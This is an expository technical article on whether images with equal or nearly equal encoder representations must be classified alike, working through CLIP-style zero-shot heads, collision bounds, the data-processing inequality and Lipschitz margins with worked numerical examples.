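# Whether inputs with the same representation must be treated the same, and what this means for deployed classifiers

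## How one encoder serves many classifiers

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers. Engineers call this list the input's vector, embedding or representation. Training a good encoder takes a lot of computing power. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented CLIP, OpenAI's pair of encoders for images and text, and reported that its largest convolutional version took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. A few organisations therefore pretrain encoders on large general collections of data, and many others build on them.

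Developers who build on an encoder add a much smaller part, the head, which takes the vector and returns a decision, such as "dog" or "no dog". If f is the encoder, g is the head and x is the input, the whole system computes g(f(x)). A downstream application is any system that uses an encoder's representation to make decisions. A single f can serve any number of applications, each with its own g.

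The head can be far smaller than the encoder. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head of about 2.1 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained to label chest X-rays. The encoder was DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, which was left unchanged. The head receives 4,096 numbers per image, condenses them to 512 and uses those to compute a score for each possible finding. *DINOv3* (2025) had already reported results at or above the best then known in object detection, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) and estimating depth from a single picture, all with light additions to the same unchanged encoder. NVIDIA offers a CLIP-type encoder commercially, as a microservice that turns an image or a text into 1,024 numbers, which customers can use for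 clustering, classification or curating a collection.

### One photograph, stage by stage

A tutorial from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, uses ImageBind to classify a file named dog_image.jpg with the labels "A car", "A bird" and "A dog". Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues built ImageBind at Meta around a pretrained CLIP-type encoder (*ImageBind*, 2023).

The program first decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. It resizes the picture so that the shorter side measures 224 pixels, cuts out the central square and rescales the values to a standard range. The encoder therefore never receives anything outside the square. Its input is a block of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

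The encoder then cuts the square into patches, as in the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language networks. An image of H by W pixels yields N = HW/P² square patches of side P. ImageBind's encoder uses patches with sides of 14 pixels, so the dog photograph becomes 256 patches of 588 numbers each. The encoder multiplies each patch by a trained matrix to produce a patch vector, which has 1,280 numbers in the size of network that ImageBind uses. It adds to this vector a second one that marks the patch's position in the image.

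In front of these 256 vectors the encoder places one more, the class token, which starts out identical for every picture. All 257 vectors pass through 32 transformer blocks. Inside each block an operation known as self-attention replaces every vector by a mixture that draws on all the others, with weights that depend on their content, so that by the last block the class token's vector has taken up material from the whole picture. The encoder keeps that vector, drops the other 256, converts it with one more matrix to 1,024 numbers and scales it to length 1. The result is the pooled embedding. It has 1,024 numbers where the cropped picture had 150,528, a reduction by a factor of 147. (Girdhar and colleagues call the final matrix a projection "head", but it comes with the pretrained network and belongs to the encoder.)

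The part specific to each application begins with the head, which computes one score for each class from the pooled embedding. A decision rule then turns the scores into an action, such as picking the class with the highest score or raising an alarm if one particular score passes a threshold. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) divides the same process into a stem that makes the patches, a body that is the transformer encoder, and a head that produces the label.

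A system that outlines objects needs location information, so it usually uses the patch vectors from the last block instead of the pooled embedding. "The representation" of a photograph is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which stage of the system it comes from.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A developer who adds a head must also decide whether to train the encoder. If the encoder's parameters stay fixed, the encoder is frozen and training changes only the head, which can be very quick. For some of their tests, Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted a linear head to frozen representations by least squares, which has an exact solution and needs no gradual training. If training also changes the encoder's parameters, the encoder is fine-tuned. For the vision transformer, this means replacing the pretraining head with a new layer that has one output per class, then continuing to train the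 whole network on the new task.

Radford and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning tends to give higher accuracy on image classification. But they judged CLIP mainly with linear classifiers on frozen features, because fine-tuning adapts the representation to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn.

A fine-tuned encoder is a new function f′. Two photographs with the same vector under f may have different vectors under f′, so a finding about the public version of an encoder may not hold for a product that has fine-tuned it. In *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026), fine-tuning changed the output of a network that completes the outlines of damaged fossil leaves. With a frozen DINOv3 encoder and a trainable decoder, the network filled in the missing parts with a generic rounded shape. After the researchers fine-tuned the encoder too, the network recovered the margins of the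 individual specimen within a few epochs (passes through the training data). The comparison does not show whether the frozen vectors lacked the detail or the deliberately light decoder could not extract it.

### Classifying by comparison with text

The head in the X-ray example had to learn from labelled images. CLIP popularized zero-shot classification, in which the head needs no labelled images and consists only of the vectors of some words.

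CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose vectors have the same length, so that one can compare a picture with a sentence. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add the results) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

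OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, without a predefined list of object categories. In each training step, the program took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the similarity of every image with every text. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

To classify a photograph, a user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog." and passes the sentences through the text encoder. The classifier picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) states the same rule. To get probabilities, the application multiplies the similarities by a constant and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each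 by their sum. The sample code in UCSC-VLAA's *Zero-Shot Image Classification*, the model card of a CLIP-type encoder, uses the constant 100. Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.30 with "dog", 0.25 with "bird" and 0.22 with "car" (invented figures). Multiplying by 100 gives 30, 25 and 22, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%, so small differences in similarity can produce a very confident answer.

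This procedure also has the form g(f(x)). Radford and colleagues point out that it is a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates. An application can compute the text vectors once, store them and reuse them for every photograph, so the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes them as static classification weights. Changing the list of words changes g but not f. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% this way, matching ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. It did poorly on more specialised tasks, such as counting objects and detecting tumours in lymph nodes.

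The wording of the class names also matters. ImageNet has one class for the crane on a building site and another for the bird. If a user enters both as "crane", the two classes have the same text vector, so any photograph gets the same score for both.

ImageBind extends the shared space to six kinds of data: images (including video), text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion sensor readings. Girdhar and colleagues froze the image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They then trained an encoder for each other kind of data to produce vectors close to those of the accompanying images, so that a video's soundtrack, for example, ends up near its frames. Classification works as in CLIP, and the code on Hugging Face's *ImageBind* page does it in one line, by multiplying the image vectors by the text vectors and applying softmax. The system scored 77.7% on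 ImageNet using the frozen OpenCLIP encoders. It also sorted recordings into 50 classes of sound with 66.9% accuracy, although it had never been trained on sounds paired with text.

Detic is an object detector that uses CLIP's text vectors to find whatever a user names. Girdhar and colleagues replaced those vectors with ImageBind's vectors for sounds, without retraining anything. Given a recording of a bark, Detic located the dog in the picture. Detic has no parameters designed for sound, but it worked because the bark's vector was close enough to the vector for the word "dog". They describe ImageBind as a research prototype that is not ready for real-world applications.

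### Equivalence classes and collisions

An encoder could keep only the average brightness of a grey-scale image. Its output would be a vector with one entry, the mean of the pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An image whose pixels are all 100 would get the vector (100), and so would a chequerboard with half its squares at 0 and half at 200.

The card and the chequerboard form an exact collision, meaning that they are different inputs with bit-for-bit identical representations. All the inputs that share a representation with an input x form its equivalence class, or fibre, written {x′ : f(x′) = f(x)}. The brightness encoder has very large classes. Even among four-pixel pictures, 8,752,741 have an average of exactly 100. A change to the input that never alters its representation is an invariance of the encoder. For example, shuffling the pixels of a photograph does not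 change their average. An encoder with no exact collisions is injective, which means that it gives every input a different vector.

Brightening one pixel in every four of the grey card from 100 to 101 raises the average to 100.25. The old card and the new one are then a near collision, meaning that their representations are very close but not equal. Whether two representations count as close depends on the measure, usually distance or cosine similarity, and on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Near collisions also don't sort inputs into classes the way equal representations do. If x and x′ share a vector, and x′ and x″ do too, then x and x″ must share it. Closeness doesn't carry over like this, since a long enough chain of tiny steps leads from the grey card to a white one.

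For real encoders, a claim that two inputs have the same representation has to specify the stage at which they match. Two files that differ only at the edges may become identical after the central crop, and they will then be identical at every later stage of the encoder. Two photographs can also have different patch vectors but the same pooled embedding. Scaling to length 1 creates exact collisions too, because it gives the same result for any two vectors that point in the same direction. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026), a study of systems that combine images and language, includes the stage in its definition. A pair of inputs counts as a "certified interface alias" at a given stage only after a comparison of cryptographic digests (short fingerprints of data) has confirmed that everything the system passes on at that stage is equal, including data type and array shape.

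### The claim

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, divide a model into a large foundational stage, common to many applications, and a small application-specific stage. They assume that the foundational stage is fixed. They argue that understanding how such a model generalises requires knowing which inputs share a representation, because "the downstream applications will treat them the same". For example, they say that every image with the same representation as a photograph of a lizard "will be treated as a lizard". Their claim concerns equal representations, although they describe the image pairs they later constructed by optimisation as having very similar ones.

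One can read the claim as being about what an application can do. If f(x) = f(x′), the application cannot treat x and x′ differently, however its developers design or train the head. On this reading, the sentence about the lizard is a prediction, and it would apply equally to a photograph of a racing car with the same vector.

One can also read it as a claim that an application ought to treat inputs with the same representation the same, because they are alike in every respect that matters. Whether that holds depends on the task. A device that switches on street lamps has no need to distinguish the grey card from the chequerboard, but a program that looks for chequerboards does. Salman and colleagues describe invariance to some changes as desirable and invariance to others as "harmful overgeneralization". According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a reused representation fails exactly when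 two inputs that require different outputs share it.

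## Identical representations: what follows and on which assumptions

Read as a claim about what an application can do, the statement by Salman and colleagues about equal representations follows from two premises:

1. The application's decision on any input x is g(f(x)).
2. Two inputs x and x′ have the same representation: f(x) = f(x′).

Therefore g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), and the decisions are equal.

The proof uses only the fact that a function returns one output for each input. Premise 1 contains nearly all the substantive assumptions. It requires that the application receives information about the input only through the representation (the bottleneck assumption), and that the encoder and the head stay the same from one input to the other.

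Labelled examples of the colliding pair don't help. Suppose a developer notices that the grey card and the chequerboard both get the vector (100), and adds them to the training data with the labels "plain" and "chequered". The head must give both the same probability p of being chequered. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, which for this pair adds up to −log(1 − p) − log p. This sum is smallest at p = ½, so further training on the pair only pushes p towards ½.

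### Heads that make random choices

A language model that receives the representation of an image usually samples each word of its answer from probabilities it has computed, so the same image can get two different answers. We can write such a decision as g(f(x), ω), where f(x) is the representation of input x and ω stands for the random numbers used in sampling. If ω is independent of the input, two inputs with the same representation have the same probability of producing each output, although individual outputs may differ.

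Suppose two images produce the same vector, and a head raises an alarm with probability 0.7 whenever it receives that vector. If the head runs once on each image, the results differ with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Two runs on the same image differ equally often, so a single disagreement is no evidence that the head can distinguish the images.

The independence condition can fail in practice. A programmer who wants reproducible results might compute the random seed from the bytes of the image file. The decision would then depend on the file through the seed as well as through the representation, so two images with the same representation could get consistently different decisions.

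### Why further reasoning does not help

*Certified Interface Aliases*, by Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, proves a general version of the argument for vision-language models, which are language models that also receive representations of images. The paper considers a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a proposed reasoning step about an image is correct. Each pair in the paper consists of two images with the same question and proposed reasoning step, which is correct for one image and wrong for the other.

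Their theorem has two assumptions. The first, factorisation, is that everything the language model receives from the image passes through the system's state at some stage k, and no later stage reads the original image or an earlier state by another route. The second is that both images come with the same question, reasoning step and text-generation settings, and that any random numbers are independent of the image.

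If the two images have exactly the same state at stage k, it follows that the verifier's outputs have the same distribution for both. Let p₀ be the probability that the verifier accepts the step for the image where it is correct, and p₁ the probability that it accepts the step where it is wrong. The accuracy on the pair, counting both images equally, is

½(p₀ + 1 − p₁).

Since p₀ = p₁, this is exactly ½. A verifier that always accepts or always rejects the step gets one image right and the other wrong.

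The result still holds if the system keeps working after it encodes the image. An operator may tell the model to look again at part of the picture, have it write several critiques and combine them, or run the same file through the same deterministic preprocessing again. These procedures all start from the same state for both images, so they don't improve accuracy at all. They also use computing time, so it is better to skip them. Only a step that gives the two images different states, or brings in new information about them, can improve accuracy.

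Cakiroglu and colleagues tested the prediction on 80 pairs of images that they had built to become identical when preprocessing shrinks them. With a fixed, deterministic critique, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored exactly ½ on these pairs. Randomly sampled critiques can give scores slightly above or below ½ in a finite test, even though the underlying probabilities are equal.

### How accurate any head can be

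Some encoders and preprocessing steps are themselves random, for example because they crop the picture at a random position. An image then has a probability distribution over representations instead of a single one. The total variation distance measures how far apart two such distributions P and P′ are:

TV(P, P′) = the largest value of |P(A) − P′(A)| over all events A.

An event here is any set of possible representations. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never produce the same representation. For an oppositely labelled pair, Cakiroglu and colleagues show that the highest accuracy that any verifier can reach from the representation is

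½(1 + TV(P, P′)).

To see why, suppose a verifier accepts the step whenever the representation falls in some set A. Its accuracy is ½(1 + P(A) − P′(A)), where P is the representation's distribution for the image for which the step is correct. The best choice of A maximizes P(A) − P′(A), and this maximum is the total variation distance between P and P′. Randomized verifiers are mixtures of such rules, so they can't be more accurate than the best of them.

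Suppose two pictures are identical except that one has a small red mark, and a random crop includes the mark's location 30% of the time. The other 70% of crops are the same for both pictures, so the total variation distance between their crop distributions is 0.3 and the highest possible accuracy is 65%. A verifier reaches this accuracy by answering "mark" when the crop contains the mark and "no mark" otherwise, which is right for 30% of the crops of the marked picture and all crops of the unmarked one.

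With a deterministic encoder, the distance can only be 0 or 1, so the limit is 50% if the representations are equal and 100% if they differ at all. A limit of 100% means only that a suitable verifier exists in principle. A trained head may still fail to separate two very similar vectors.

The result for one pair leads to a limit for a whole population of oppositely labelled pairs. If a fraction κ of the pairs collide exactly, every verifier scores ½ on those and at most 1 on the rest, so its accuracy is at most

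κ × ½ + (1 − κ) × 1 = 1 − κ/2.

If 4% of the pairs collide, no head can exceed 0.04 × ½ + 0.96 = 98% accuracy. A head reaches 98% only if it classifies every image in the other pairs correctly.

The 4% is a share of pairs, and the formula gives the two members of each pair equal weight. In use, one kind of input may be much more common than the other. Suppose 1,000 photographs have the same vector, and 900 of them show a dog. A head that answers "dog" classifies 90% of them correctly, and no head that receives only the vector can do better on average. A system can therefore make few errors overall even if it cannot separate the two members of a colliding pair.

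### The data-processing inequality

The theorem about colliding pairs is an extreme case of the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let y be the correct label, x the input and z a representation computed from x. Then

I(x; y) ≥ I(z; y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Consider two colliding images with opposite labels, each equally likely to arrive. The image determines the label, which is worth one bit of information, while the representation gives zero bits. No later computation on z can restore the missing bit.

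In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove that an optimal classifier that receives the representation z makes at least as many errors as one that receives the input x. An optimal classifier here knows the true probabilities and always chooses the more likely of two classes.

This doesn't mean that developers should avoid encoders. A classifier trained on a limited number of examples is not optimal, and Turgeman and Tirer prove that discarding part of the input can make it better. They study two classes of points scattered around two centres in d dimensions. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging N training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. Its probability of error is approximately

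Q( √S / √( (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²) + 1 ) ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and S measures how well separated the classes are. A suitable linear map reduces the points to k dimensions without moving the centres closer together. The formula for the error stays the same except that k replaces d, so the error falls.

For example, if the centres are four standard deviations apart (S = 4) and each class has ten training examples, the formula gives an error of about 30% with 1,000 dimensions and about 10% after a reduction to 100. The optimal classifier would err about 2.3% of the time in either case. The linear map gives vast numbers of different inputs exactly the same representation, but this does no harm here because the directions it removes contain only noise.

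*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text, which contains the same information as the original for anyone with unlimited computing power. A reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it, so decryption increases the information this reader can use, although it can't increase mutual information. Collisions are different because no computation on a vector can distinguish two images that share it. Two different messages encrypted with the same key still have different ciphertexts, so the right computation can tell them apart.

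### Ways around the bottleneck

The conclusion may fail if information about the input reaches the application by another path. With this side input s, the decision becomes g(f(x), s), so two images with the same f(x) but different s can get different decisions.

A second encoder is one source of side inputs. If a product passes each image through encoders f₁ and f₂ and gives both vectors to the head, the relevant representation is the combination (f₁(x), f₂(x)), so two images collide only if they collide under both encoders. A direct path for the original pixels has a similar effect, provided it branches off before the stage at which the images become equal. But extra paths don't rule out collisions. VisualPRM-8B receives an image both as nine tiles and as a small overview, and Cakiroglu and colleagues still built 20 pairs of images that were identical in both forms.

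Extra information about the image may also fail to improve the decision. In one test on 80 colliding pairs, the representation was recomputed from a higher-resolution crop of the centre of each picture. Accuracy rose on 13 pairs, stayed the same on 60 and fell on 7. The crop was chosen without regard to the question, so a system that picked the relevant region might do better.

Metadata can separate inputs with the same representation too. Suppose two chest X-rays have the same vector v, and a hospital's system also gives the classifier head g each patient's age. The decisions are g(v, 30) for one patient and g(v, 80) for the other, which may well differ. Swapping the ages would swap the decisions, because the system still can't distinguish the X-rays.

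A head may read an earlier layer of the encoder, so a program that outlines objects with the patch vectors may treat two photographs differently even though their pooled embeddings are equal. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* uses the term "model metamers" for different sounds or images that produce the same activations at a given stage of a model. In many models, only very similar inputs match at the early stages, and the set of matching inputs can grow at later ones. A match at a late stage doesn't imply a match at an earlier one, so a finding about the pooled embedding is weak evidence about applications that use earlier layers.

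Fine-tuning can separate two inputs that had the same representation under the original encoder, but it changes only the trainable parts. If two images become identical when the program shrinks them to the encoder's input size, retraining the encoder cannot separate them as long as the shrinking step stays the same.

Some applications also use earlier inputs. A security camera might raise an alarm only after motion in three successive frames, so the same frame can trigger the alarm at one moment and not at another, depending on the stored history. If that history consists only of representations, two cameras that start in the same state and receive frames with equal representations at every step will have equal memories after each frame and make the same decisions throughout, even if the frames themselves differ.

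A vision-language model also receives a question, so it can answer "three" when a user asks how many marks a picture contains and "red" when the user asks about their colour, even though the picture's representation is the same both times. The question may also contain information that the representation lacks. For example, "Is the third mark red?" suggests that there are at least three marks. Cakiroglu and colleagues give an artificial example in which the image representation never changes and two questions are equally likely. One action helps only with the first question, and another helps only with the second. A system that reads the question can always choose correctly, while a system that reads only the representation can be right at most half the time.

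### Two applications, one colliding pair

The argument compares two inputs within one application, so it does not constrain how the decisions of different applications relate. Suppose a photograph of a lizard and a photograph of a racing car have the same vector, which a head converts into a score of 0.7 for "animal". A wildlife camera that saves every picture scoring above 0.5 saves both photographs, while a camera with a threshold of 0.9 discards both.

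The shared vector also does not guarantee that an application will treat the racing car as a lizard. That follows only if the application treats the photograph of the lizard as a lizard. If it mistakes the lizard for a stick, it will treat the racing car as a stick too.

### What equal decisions reveal

Inputs with equal representations get equal decisions, but the converse doesn't hold. An alarm that never goes off makes the same decision about every input, whatever its encoder does. The class scores can also be equal while the representations differ. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with an invertible image classifier. The input can be reconstructed exactly from such a network's full output, so different images always have different full outputs.

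The classifier uses only 1,000 of the network's output numbers, one score for each ImageNet class. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network classifies about as well as the standard network ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%.

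They also trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point lies on, one of radius 1 and one of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It classified the test points with 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions. They then trained a second classifier on the numbers that the first one did not use, and it did not have this problem. The full representation therefore contained the missing distinction, and a different head could use it.

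Chance-level accuracy is weak evidence of a collision, because a model can also perform at chance when the representations differ. In some control tests, Cakiroglu and colleagues left the images at full size, so the two images in each pair had different representations. The verifier's accuracy was still between 49.75% and 50.28%. Its internal scores for the two images differed, but too little or too inconsistently to improve its judgements.

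Equal treatment by every possible head does prove that two representations are equal. If f(x) and f(x′) differ, someone can build a head that returns 1 for the vector f(x) and 0 for everything else. A linear head is enough. With the weights w = f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two scores is

w · f(x) − w · f(x′) = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²,

which is greater than zero unless the vectors are equal. A threshold between the scores then separates the inputs.

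A limited set of heads may give the same outputs for two inputs whose representations differ. For example, a zero-shot classifier with the labels "car", "bird" and "dog" compares each image vector with three text vectors. Two image vectors of 1,024 numbers can have the same three similarities and still differ in many directions, so another list of labels might distinguish them.

Knowing an application's decision for every input may not be enough to determine what its encoder preserves, because many pairs of encoder and head can produce exactly the same decisions. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) calls the set of all such pairs a fibre. He proves that the decisions determine a property of the representation if and only if that property is the same for every permitted pair in the fibre.

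To show how the condition can fail, he adds some further information q(x) to the representation and has the head ignore it:

f*(x) = (f(x), q(x)) and g*(u, v) = g(u).

The new system makes the same decision as the old one for every input. Suppose a street-lamp switch uses the brightness encoder, and an engineer adds a second number, which the switch ignores, that is 1 for chequerboards and 0 for everything else. The lamps go on and off exactly as before, so nobody can tell from them which encoder is installed, even though the grey card and the chequerboard have the same representation under the old encoder but not under the new one.

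Sevetlidis applied the same construction to several image collections. In OfficeHome, whose pictures come from several visual domains, he appended each picture's domain to its representation. The classifier's decisions did not change, but a separate classifier that predicted the domain from the representation improved from 66.7% to 100% accuracy. This improvement was inevitable because the representation now included the domain, but it could not be detected from the original classifier's decisions.

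He also compared networks that classified photographs as waterbirds or landbirds with similar accuracy, without forcing their decisions to match. Ordinary training reached 87.7% accuracy, and training with a narrow internal layer reached 88.3%. A simple classifier predicted from the representation whether the background was land or water, with a balanced accuracy of 88.7% for the ordinary network and 82.1% for the narrow one. Networks with similar accuracy on the birds can therefore carry different amounts of information about the background.

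If a deterministic application with no side inputs makes different decisions about two inputs, their representations must differ. Inferring from equal outputs that two inputs have the same representation requires an extra assumption, for example that the head is injective. A head that outputs only "dog" or "no dog" can't be injective if the encoder produces more than two vectors.

Measuring the representation directly makes that assumption unnecessary. For their digest comparison, Cakiroglu and colleagues listed every field that the preprocessing program passed to the model (five for Qwen2.5-VL and three for LLaVA-1.5). They altered each field separately to confirm that the digest changed. The method requires a complete list, because two inputs with equal digests could still differ in an omitted field.

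## Nearly identical representations: when a classifier can still tell inputs apart

The proof for equal representations doesn't apply when two vectors differ, because the head may give them different outputs however close they are. For example, a head that raises an alarm for scores above 0.5 will raise one at 0.5001 but not at 0.4999.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, give the example of the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10). Their cosine similarity is 361/365, or about 0.989, but the entries rise in the first vector and fall in the second. A linear head can separate them by subtracting the last entry from the first, which gives −2 for the first vector and 2 for the second. *Certified Interface Aliases* therefore does not accept any similarity threshold as proof that a visual detail failed to reach the model.

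### How far a linear score can move

A linear head computes the score s(z) = w · z + b, where z is the representation, w the list of weights and b a constant. For two representations z and z′ the constant cancels:

s(z) − s(z′) = w · (z − z′).

This dot product equals the length of w times the length of z − z′ times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never larger than 1, so

|s(z) − s(z′)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖z − z′‖.

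If the head answers "yes" to positive scores, its margin on z is |s(z)|, the distance from the score to the threshold. If the margin is greater than ‖w‖ ‖z − z′‖, the head must make the same decision on z and z′. If it is smaller, the decisions may differ.

If a linear classifier's weight vector has length 5 and two input vectors are 0.1 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.5. With a decision threshold of 0, if the first vector scores 2, the second scores at least 1.5 and gets the same answer. If the first scores 0.3, the second may score anything from −0.2 to 0.8, so it may get a different answer.

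With several classes, the difference between the scores of classes i and j is also a linear score, with weights wᵢ − wⱼ, so the same bound applies to it with ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ in place of ‖w‖.

### A zero-shot example

In a zero-shot classifier the weights are the text vectors of the labels, multiplied by a constant such as 100. All vectors have length 1, so the distance between two of them follows from their cosine similarity c:

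‖u − v‖ = √(2 − 2c).

Consider two images with a similarity of 0.95, the threshold above which *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) counted images as similar for CLIP. They lie √0.1 = 0.316 apart. Let the two label vectors have a similarity of 0.8, which puts them 0.632 apart. This is a realistic figure, since *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) measured similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between CLIP's vectors for different prompts. The gap between the two class scores can then change by up to

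100 × 0.316 × 0.632 = 20.

A gap of 10 gives the first label a probability of 99.995%, and a gap of −10 gives it 0.005%. Two images with a similarity of 0.95 can therefore get opposite labels, both with near certainty. The last column of the table gives the probability that the more likely label for one image must reach before the bound guarantees the same label for the other.

| Similarity of the images | Distance | Largest change in the gap | Probability needed |
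|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.316 | 20 | 99.9999998% |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 8.9 | 99.99% |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 0.9999 | 0.014 | 0.9 | 71% |

Vectors that reach the bound exist. Three dimensions are enough:

- labels: (0.949, 0.316, 0) and (0.949, −0.316, 0)
- images: (0.264, 0.158, 0.952) and (0.264, −0.158, 0.952)

The two labels have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the two images have a similarity of 0.95. The first image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 with the two labels, and the second has 0.20 and 0.30. Multiplying these by 100 gives a gap between the label scores of 10 for the first image and −10 for the second. This change in the gap is the largest possible at these similarities because the difference between the images points in the same direction as the difference between the labels.

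A difference in a random direction would change the gap much less. In 1,024 dimensions, its component along any particular line is typically about 1/√1024 = 1/32 of its length, so the gap would change by about 0.6 instead of 20. But differences between real photographs are not random, and someone who alters an image by optimisation can look for the direction that changes the gap most.

Li and colleagues tested CLIP on What'sUp, a collection of photographs showing the same household objects in different arrangements. In one part, the two photographs in each pair differ in whether one object is to the left or the right of another, and their pooled embeddings have an average similarity above 0.99. CLIP had to choose between a "left" and a "right" caption for each photograph. It chose correctly for 49.0% of the photographs but got both right in only 1.9% of the pairs, whereas guessing independently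 for each photograph would get both right in 25%. These two figures imply that CLIP chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of the pairs, so this classifier nearly always treated nearly identical embeddings the same.

### Heads with several layers

The bound for linear heads has a general form. A function g is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′.

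The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the function can stretch a difference between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to bound this constant for a network. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can lengthen a vector. Most common activation functions, including ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), have a constant of 1. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants.

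A classifier's final decision can't be Lipschitz unless it is always the same, because it jumps at the boundary between classes. The definition therefore applies to the class scores. If the scores as a whole have constant L and the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, the decision can't change for any vector closer than

m / (L√2).

The √2 arises because one score can fall while the other rises, and both changes widen the gap between them. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, derives the corresponding result for other measures of distance.

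Suppose a classifier head has two linear layers, with spectral norms of 3 and 4, and a ReLU between them. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 12. If "dog" scores 5 above the next label for some unit vector, every unit vector within a distance of 5/(12 × 1.414) = 0.295 also gets the label "dog". This guarantee covers all unit vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to the original. It doesn't cover those with a similarity of 0.95, though they may still get the same label.

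Brau and colleagues warn that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a number much larger than the network's true constant. Developers who want useful guarantees can build networks from layers whose constants are at most 1 and train them to produce large margins. Brau and colleagues exclude attention layers from their statement that standard networks are Lipschitz, so the multiplication rule doesn't directly give a constant for the language part of a vision-language model.

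A guarantee of this kind concerns stability only, so it covers confident mistakes as well as correct answers.

An encoder may have a Lipschitz constant too, but a small one doesn't prevent collisions. It ensures that similar images get similar vectors, but very different images can still get similar vectors too. For example, an encoder that gives every image the same vector has the smallest possible constant, 0.

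### Chains of near collisions

Each representation in a series can be close to the next while the first and last are far apart, as the small steps from the grey card to a white one showed. Cosine similarity can fall quickly over such steps. Vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are 18.2° apart. If a second step of 18.2° continues in the same direction, the first and third vectors are 36.4° apart and have a similarity of only 0.805. After five steps the similarity to the first vector is about zero, and after ten the vector points in nearly the opposite direction.

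If a program puts every two inputs with nearly identical representations in the same class, chains of such pairs could put all inputs in one class. A developer can instead divide the representation space into cells, for example by rounding each entry of a vector, and treat all vectors in a cell alike. But two almost equal vectors on either side of a cell's border would then be in different classes.

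Chains also show why no useful head can always give the same label to two inputs with nearly identical vectors. Suppose a sequence of photographs leads from a lizard to a racing car, and each photograph's vector is very close to the next one's. If the head labels the first photograph "lizard" and the last "car", the label must change somewhere along the sequence, so at least one pair of neighbours gets different labels.

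### Why a similarity of 0.95 has no fixed meaning

Trained encoders often crowd their vectors into a narrow part of the space, a property known as anisotropy, so even unrelated inputs can have a high cosine similarity. If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, the similarity between unrelated inputs would be near 0. With 768 numbers per vector, it would typically deviate from 0 by about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04, and a similarity of 0.95 would be extraordinary. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the average similarity between two texts ranged from 0.28 to 0.50 with the sentence encoder SBERT, depending on which text fields it received, and was extremely high with DeBERTa, another language encoder.

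The effect on similarity is easy to calculate for an artificial encoder whose vectors all have the form

z = √0.9 c + √0.1 r,

where c is a direction common to all inputs and r is a unit vector, perpendicular to c, that depends on the input. Two inputs with perpendicular individual parts have a similarity of 0.9. A similarity of 0.95 means that their individual parts are 60° apart, which is hardly a near collision. The common part cancels in z − z′, so it doesn't stop a linear head from separating them. The head only needs weights about 3.2 times as large as it would for the individual parts alone.

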